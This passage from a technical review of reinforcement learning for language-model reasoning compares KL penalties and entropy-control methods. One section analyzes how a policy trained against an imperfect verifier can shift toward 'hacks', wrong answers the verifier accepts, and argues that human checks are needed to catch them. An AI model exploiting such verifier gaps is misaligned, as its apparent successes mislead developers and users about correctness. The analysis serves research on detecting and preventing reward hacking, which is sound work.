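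This is probably because reinforcement learning makes some of the responses the policy already produces more common and others rarer. Supervised fine-tuning can instead train the model on text it would almost never write, which forces a larger change.

Huang and colleagues trained a DAPO model with an entropy penalty but no KL penalty, then tested it on two visual question-answering benchmarks outside its training data. It averaged 65.4%, up from 61.4% before training. *Olmo 3* also reports gains on chat and safety benchmarks without a KL penalty.

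This evidence covers skills close to the training tasks better than distant ones. Answering questions about images is fairly close to solving problems about images, and *Olmo 3* trained on general chat as well as mathematics. A model trained for thousands of steps on competition problems could still lose its ability to use a rare language or writing style, and neither test would detect the loss.

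*RL's Razor* doesn't show that the penalty is redundant. It mainly compares unpenalized reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and finds that reinforcement learning forgets less. This doesn't establish that it forgets as little as penalized reinforcement learning. If forgetting increases with divergence from the reference model, a penalty that lowers the divergence could reduce forgetting further. However, there isn't yet clear evidence of harm from forgetting in this setting, and no study has isolated removing the penalty as a cause.

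### Errors that the verifier accepts

Part of the case for dropping the penalty is that a program is harder to fool than a learned reward model, but programs still make mistakes. Unit tests, for example, may accept code that fails on inputs they don't cover. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a verifier that accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. Correct responses and hacks both receive a reward of 1.

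They follow exact gradient ascent on the reward alone, with no KL penalty. Correct responses, hacks and rejected responses each have a total probability, and the logarithm of each total has a gradient. Let $u$ be the gradient for correct responses minus the one for rejected responses, and let $v$ be the gradient for hacks minus the one for correct responses. If $q$ is the share of hacks among accepted responses, that share grows exactly when

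$$u\cdot v + q\,|v|^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. The second term grows with the share of hacks, because hacks contribute more to the gradient when they are more common.

If there are only three possible responses (one correct, one hack and one rejected), each with its own logit, the first term of the condition is −1 and the second is $2q$. The hacks' share of accepted responses therefore grows only if it is already more than half. If the model starts with 20% correct responses, 2% hacks and 78% rejected responses, hacks fall to about 0.6% by the time the verifier accepts 99% of responses. If it starts with 2% correct responses and 20% hacks, correct responses fall to about 0.6% instead.

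With a KL penalty and no entropy bonus, the optimum instead keeps correct responses and hacks in the same ratio as in the reference model, because both earn the same reward. In the first example, rejected responses almost vanish, and the policy ends with 90.9% correct responses and 9.1% hacks. The penalty prevents the hacks from either becoming dominant or disappearing. In the second example, it preserves a 9.1% share of correct responses, which training without a penalty would nearly eliminate.

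These figures follow from the formulas for the simplest possible policy. In a real network, shared parameters can make a hack spread even when it starts out less common than correct responses. The example still shows that the penalty's effect depends on which kind of accepted response is more common at the start.

A limit on the divergence also limits how often the policy can exploit the verifier. Let $h_0$ be the probability of a hack under the reference model, $h$ the probability under the policy, and $D$ the KL divergence over whole responses. Sorting responses into hacks and everything else can only lower the divergence, so

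$$h\log\frac{h}{h_0} + (1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-h_0} \;\le\; D.$$

This is a standard property of KL divergence. If $h_0$ is 1%, it gives the following limits:

| Divergence over the response (nats) | Highest possible share of hacks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 4.6 or more | 100% |

The limit is useful only when the policy stays very close to the reference model. At the divergences per token that Brantley and colleagues measured, the total over a 500-token response is 45 to 85 nats. At 45 nats, the limit allows a policy that produces only hacks, unless the reference model gives hacks a probability below about $3 \times 10^{-20}$. A penalty weak enough to permit long reasoning therefore gives almost no guarantee of this kind.

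Moya and colleagues show that no choice of KL coefficient can guarantee fewer hacks without risking correct responses. Two tasks can have the same verifier but differ in which accepted responses are correct. Training on either task produces the same prompts, responses and rewards, so the training record can't be used to tell them apart. A change that reduces hacks in one task may reduce correct responses in the other. A KL penalty uses only the policy, the reference model and the reward, none of which resolves this ambiguity. The guarantee requires new information about correctness, such as human checks of some accepted answers.

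In the language-model experiment, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on checking answers reversed the trend. This result supports checking answers, but it doesn't establish that removing a KL penalty caused the errors. The mathematics suggests that restoring a weak penalty would offer little protection.

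## What do recipes without the penalty use instead, and can it tell noise from useful variety?

Recipes without a KL penalty mostly control either the amount of entropy in the policy or where that entropy can grow. Methods that control only the amount can't distinguish noise from useful variety, because a few junk tokens and many sensible choices can produce the same average entropy. Methods that restrict entropy to likely tokens can separate the two at first, but they usually rely on the current policy's own probabilities, which change as noise spreads. Developers can still use a frozen reference model as a fixed baseline for monitoring training, even when the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.

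### Holding entropy near a target

The adaptive entropy bonus of He and colleagues has a target of 0.2 nats. If $H_k$ is the token entropy at step $k$, the bonus coefficient $\alpha_k$ follows

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{if } H_k > 0.2 \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + 0.005 & \text{if } H_k < 0.2 \\ c_k - 0.005 & \text{if } H_k > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

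starting from $c_0 = 0$. In the training of their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, entropy generally stayed above the target and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried the same controller on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, setting the target to the model's entropy before training. Entropy fell sharply at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 ended higher than in a run without the controller, so a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

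But a floor alone doesn't stop runaway entropy growth, because the controller does nothing when entropy is above the target. In the multimodal DAPO baseline from the previous section, entropy rose out of control without any entropy bonus, and this controller would have stayed off during that rise.

The rule can also overshoot. After 20 steps below the target, the coefficient is 0.1, which is 20 times the value at which Jiang and colleagues saw entropy explode. The bonus can't switch off until the next batch. When training their released models, He and colleagues made only one or two updates per batch, which limits the overshoot, but sixteen updates would give entropy much more time to grow.

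Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, control entropy in both directions and without a bonus. They change the weight of sampled tokens that have a probability above 0.95. Such a token lowers entropy in a right response and raises it in a wrong one. EntroPIC multiplies its contribution by $1 + a_k$ in a right response and by $1 - a_k$ in a wrong one, where

$$a_k = K_p\,(H_k - H^*) + K_i\sum_{j<k}(H_j - H^*).$$

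Here $H^*$ is the target entropy, set to 0.1 nats, with $K_p = 1$ and $K_i = 0.01$. If entropy is 0.3, the first term is 0.2, so these tokens count 1.2 times as much in right responses and 0.8 times as much in wrong ones. While entropy stays at 0.3, the sum adds another 0.002 to the correction at every step. Engineers call this proportional-integral control.

The tests started from Qwen3-8B-Base after supervised fine-tuning. When the samples always came from the current policy, EntroPIC kept entropy at the target and averaged 58.7% on six mathematics benchmarks. Plain GRPO averaged 55.2%, and the controller by He and colleagues, which kept entropy above the target, averaged 56.9%. With outdated samples, EntroPIC reached 54.7% and GRPO 49.3%.

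EntroPIC has to act early, though. In a full entropy explosion the distribution is nearly uniform, so hardly any sampled token has a probability above 0.95, and almost no tokens are left to reweight.

Both controllers also treat entropy the same whether it comes from junk tokens or from a choice among sensible words. Suppose a policy puts 98.82% of its probability on one token at every position and spreads the other 1.18% evenly over 99,999 junk tokens. Its token entropy is 0.20 nats, exactly He and colleagues' target, and a response of 3,072 tokens contains about 36 junk tokens. A second policy chooses evenly among ten sensible words at about one position in twelve and puts all its probability on one sensible word everywhere else. It has nearly the same entropy and writes no junk.

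### Limiting the updates that change entropy

Many recipes have no entropy target and only change which updates count, most simply by moving the clipping bounds. Hao and colleagues found that loosening the upper bound or tightening the lower one raises entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern with random rewards in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and with true rewards in a 3-billion-parameter one.

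In experiments by Jin and colleagues, entropy rose during training with an upper clipping bound of 0.28 and fell with the usual 0.2. More updates per batch made both changes faster. The bound therefore determines whether entropy rises or falls but not the level it reaches, so someone has to monitor entropy and adjust the bound, as Mistral's researchers did.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, two methods that Cui and others introduced in 2025, are more selective. Both score each sampled token by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplying the two differences. A high score means that the token's update strongly lowers entropy, as when a likely token appears in a correct response.

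Clip-Cov removes a small random selection of high-scoring tokens from the update. By default, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* removes 0.02% of all tokens, chosen from those that score between 1 and 5. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty to them. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists the same 0.02% share and a penalty coefficient of 1.

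Despite its name, KL-Cov probably doesn't restore the penalty that these recipes dropped. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* describes the divergence as running from the current policy to $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the batch, but Jiang and colleagues say KL-Cov needs extra computation for the divergence from the original model. The first account is more specific and seems more likely to be right. If so, the term slows the policy's movement on selected tokens within a batch but doesn't tie the policy to any fixed model.

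The choice of model matters little for noise because of how KL-Cov selects tokens. A junk token in a correct response has a low log-probability and a high advantage, so its score is negative and KL-Cov never penalizes it.

Results for the two methods vary. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page by the methods' developers, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the baseline once the baseline's entropy had levelled off. The average over seven mathematics benchmarks was:

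| Model | GRPO | Higher upper bound | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

Verma also succeeded with Clip-Cov after the earlier versions with an entropy bonus had failed. Entropy settled into a band that drifted slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, however, Clip-Cov averaged 43.0%, while a run without entropy control averaged 44.2%.

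Yang and colleagues found that both methods let entropy rise and made training unstable when samples came from the current policy. The KL-Cov result is puzzling because a penalty toward $\pi_{\text{old}}$ has no effect with one update per batch, so the method should behave like plain GRPO, whose entropy fell. Their implementation may differ from the formula, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

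### Limiting where entropy may grow

Shen's method, AEnt, keeps the entropy bonus but computes it over only the more likely tokens. If $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of those tokens at position $s$, then

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}(s)}\pi(b\mid s)}, \qquad \tilde H = -\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}(s)}\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s).$$

Tokens outside the set earn no bonus, but the set's definition is ambiguous. Shen keeps the "top $(1-p)$ percent tokens", with $p = 0.33$ in one experiment and 0.25 in another. If that means a percentage of the vocabulary, as the wording suggests, $p = 0.33$ leaves 67,000 of 100,000 tokens in the set, nearly all of them junk, and lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.51 to 11.11 nats. If it means a share of the probability, the set is usually tiny.

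AEnt also adjusts its coefficient. In the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the rule was

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + 0.002\,\max(0.15-\tilde H,\,0) - 0.002\,\max(\tilde H-0.24,\,0),$$

with $\alpha$ confined to the range from 0.0006 to 0.009. This looks like a floor and a ceiling, but the coefficient never reaches zero. Above 0.24 nats the bonus still pushes entropy up, only less, and the reward has to bring entropy down. That was enough to prevent the sharp growth in entropy and response length that Shen saw with a constant coefficient.

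AEnt averaged 46.8% across Shen's six benchmarks, compared with 45.2% for an ordinary bonus and 45.0% for plain GRPO. In the second experiment, on a distilled reasoning model of the same size, the averages were 64.4%, 62.5% and 61.6%. The gains are consistent but small. AEnt changes both the token set and the coefficient, so these results don't show how much the token set contributes.

SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, restricts entropy more tightly, in three steps:

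1. At each position, take the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$. Rescale their probabilities to sum to 1 and compute the entropy. This is the top-p mask.
2. Keep only the positions where this entropy is highest within the response, and average over them to get $\bar H$. This is the peak-entropy mask.
3. Subtract $\lambda(\bar H - H_0)^2$ from the objective, where $H_0$ is the value of $\bar H$ at the start of training. Jiang and colleagues call this self-anchored regularization.

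The last term has the same gradient as an entropy bonus with the coefficient $2\lambda(H_0 - \bar H)$. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the coefficient is 0.002 when $\bar H$ is 0.2 nats below its starting value and −0.01 when $\bar H$ is 1 nat above it. SIREN therefore penalizes entropy that rises above its starting value, and the penalty grows with the distance.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL term and removed the parts of SIREN in turn. The first column of scores is the average accuracy of single responses over five benchmarks. The second is the accuracy of the most common answer among 8 or 32 responses.

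| Training method | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy control | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary bonus of 0.001 | 44.5% | 49.2% |
| KL-Cov | 44.5% | 49.5% |
| SIREN | 46.1% | 54.6% |
| SIREN without the top-p mask | 43.1% | 49.2% |
| SIREN without the peak-entropy mask | 44.0% | 48.9% |
| SIREN without the target | 30.6% | 44.3% |
| Target only, no masks | 43.6% | 52.3% |

Removing the target reduced accuracy the most, and entropy grew far too high even with both masks. With the target in place, adding the masks raised average accuracy by 2.5 points. SIREN's lead over the run without entropy control shrank to 0.7 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and was 1.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

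Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, worry about losing useful unlikely words, such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often open a new line of reasoning. Their method, Lp-Reg, treats a token as noise if its probability is below 2% of the most likely token's. It drops those tokens and rescales the rest into a distribution $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$. It then penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}\|\pi)$, but only at positions where the sampled token

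- was among the least likely 1% in the batch (0.5% for the larger model),
- passed the noise filter, and
- belonged to a wrong response.

A short calculation shows what this penalty does. Let $M$ be the total probability of the tokens that pass the filter. If $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ comes from the current policy, it equals $\pi/M$ on those tokens, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{a\ \text{kept}}\frac{\pi(a)}{M}\log\frac{1}{M} = -\log M.$$

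The penalty depends only on how much probability fails the filter. With $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ held fixed, its gradient pushes the filtered-out tokens down by a total of $1-M$ and the kept ones up by the same amount. Unlike AEnt's bonus, Lp-Reg therefore pushes junk tokens down directly, but at no more than 1% of positions.

On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.2% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4% for GRPO and 50.4% for GRPO with an entropy bonus of 0.002. On Qwen2.5-32B, the averages were 52.5%, 48.6% and 23.3%. Huang, Xu and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps without a collapse. Without the filter, entropy exploded and accuracy collapsed. This is the best evidence among these methods that separating noise from useful unlikely words matters, and that the policy's own probabilities are enough to do so for a while.

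### Masks that move with the policy

A mask built from the current policy changes as the policy changes, so noise tokens that have gained probability can enter the mask. The table uses the example with ten sensible tokens and 99,990 noise tokens. It compares a SIREN-style mask that covers 95% of the probability, Lp-Reg's filter, and the negative log-probability of each noise token under a frozen reference model that gives noise 1% in total.

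| Policy's noise share | Noise tokens inside the 95% mask | Noise tokens that pass the 2% filter | $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ per noise token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 16.1 |
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 16.1 |
| 6% | about 16,700 | 0 | 16.1 |
| 10% | about 50,000 | 0 | 16.1 |
| 50% | about 90,000 | 0 | 16.1 |
| 99.6% | about 95,000 | all 99,990 | 16.1 |

The mask works perfectly until noise has 5% of the probability. Beyond that, thousands of noise tokens pass it, and the entropy bonus starts to reward them. Lp-Reg's filter keeps out thinly spread noise until its total probability is much higher. It is weaker against concentrated noise. At a position where each sensible token has a probability of about 9.9%, a single noise token passes the filter once its probability reaches 0.2%.

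Token rankings also shift. In ordinary GRPO runs where entropy was falling, Huang, Xu and colleagues found that words like "wait" kept a higher average probability than irrelevant words like "cost", though they acknowledge that no threshold separates the two perfectly. In the model Jiang and colleagues examined, whose entropy had exploded, many of the top-ranked tokens were meaningless, so a filter based on rank or relative probability would have kept them.

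AEnt, SIREN and Lp-Reg all build the mask from the policy being trained or from the recent copy that generated the batch. A developer could instead build it from a frozen reference model, which assigns the same probabilities to a given text at step 3,000 as at step 1. This would require a forward pass through the reference model but no KL penalty.

A KL penalty to the frozen model does little to discourage some noise, such as random digits and text that continues an already garbled passage. It also discourages some good text that the policy has newly learned to write, just as it discourages junk, because the frozen model gives that text a low probability. The masks don't discourage this new text, which is their main advantage for long training runs.

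### Reference surprise as a monitor

A developer who drops the penalty can still log what the reference model's probabilities reveal. Rearranging the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term on the right is the reference surprise, the average negative log-probability of the policy's tokens under the reference model. Two policies can therefore have equal entropy and write very different text, as long as one policy's surprise and divergence both exceed the other's by the same amount.

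Suppose that after "The sky is" the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.3, "clear" 0.199 and the fragment "qx" 0.001. Two trained policies each put 0.6 on "blue" and 0.3 on "grey", but one puts the remaining 0.1 on "clear" and the other puts it on "qx".

| Policy (blue, grey, clear, qx) | Entropy | Reference surprise | KL to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 0.5, 0.3, 0.199, 0.001 | 1.036 | 1.036 | 0 |
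| Sensible: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.898 | 0.939 | 0.041 |
| Noisy: 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.1 | 0.898 | 1.468 | 0.570 |

An entropy curve can't distinguish the last two rows. The surprise differs by 0.53 nats, all of it from one token.

Measuring this doesn't require a penalty or any change to training. The reference model only has to score text the policy has already generated, and a few hundred responses saved every fifty steps would be enough to plot a curve. The scoring can happen after training, so the reference model doesn't have to be in memory during the run.

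Rare noise tokens barely change the average surprise under the reference model. Three noise tokens at 16.1 nats each, in a response of 3,072 tokens, raise it by only 0.016 nats. It is more sensitive to count very surprising tokens, such as those with a reference probability below one in a million (a surprise above 13.8 nats). The natural baseline is the same count in text sampled from the reference model.

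Surprise also misses noise that is likely under the reference model, and repetition even lowers surprise. High surprise doesn't prove that text is bad, either. If the reference model starts a check of its own work 1% of the time, each check adds 4.6 nats of surprise at that position, however useful it is. Developers can use a rise in surprise to choose which samples to read.

Jiang and colleagues have published a version of this measurement. They computed the original model's perplexity, the exponential of its average surprise, on responses from several trained models. Perplexity was highest on SIREN's responses, which they took as a sign of broader exploration. Perplexity alone can't show this, because junk would raise it too, but SIREN's higher accuracy makes the interpretation plausible. However, they sampled the responses at a temperature of 0.6, which suppresses most junk tokens, so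 we can learn little from the measurement about how noisy the policies were during training.

### What an entropy curve misses

Jin and colleagues trained models on mathematics alone and compared the models' entropy with their benchmark scores. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1. One column uses average accuracy over 64 responses, and the other uses the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries.

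| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (science and mathematics) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

No single level of entropy is good for everything. The mathematics results in the second column fit the idea that variety helps when a model gets many tries. The strong negative correlation for programming is harder to interpret. Entropy usually falls during training, so any skill that improves with training will correlate negatively with entropy, whether or not low entropy is the cause.

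Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used the same 8,000 problems for every method and ran each method once, so small differences in the results mean little. The methods' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the best average over five benchmarks, while KL-Cov had the best average in the larger model. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training but still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, within three points of GRPO in both sizes.

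Part of the problem is that the average entropy covers both right and wrong responses. Yu, Li and Wu compared the two on the same questions and found higher token entropy in wrong responses for all twelve trained models, clearly in ten. A change in accuracy alone can therefore move the entropy curve. If right responses average 0.3 nats and wrong ones 0.5, a model that goes from 20% to 70% right drops from 0.46 to 0.36 nats, even though entropy within each group stays the same.

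They also tried to measure useful variety directly. They grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated how many effectively different strategies remained after training. Every trained model they could score had lost some strategies. GTPO kept the fewest, 83.7% and 85.9% of the original number, and it also solved the fewest MATH500 problems within 64 tries. In GTPO's case, very low entropy did accompany a loss of variety, though single-try accuracy barely reflected that loss.

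Control can fail suddenly. In one run, the larger model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered. (The paper's results table gives 72.8% for the earlier checkpoint, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. With nearly every response wrong, most updates around the collapse contained neither a difference in reward nor any token that Clip-Cov would have selected, so neither the reward nor the method helped the policy recover.

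A penalty toward a frozen reference model would still have produced a gradient in those updates, but nobody has tested whether it would have prevented or reversed the collapse. The published figures don't show what the overlong responses contained. Measuring their surprise under the reference model could help, because endless repetition would lower it and a slide from normal text into gibberish would raise it.
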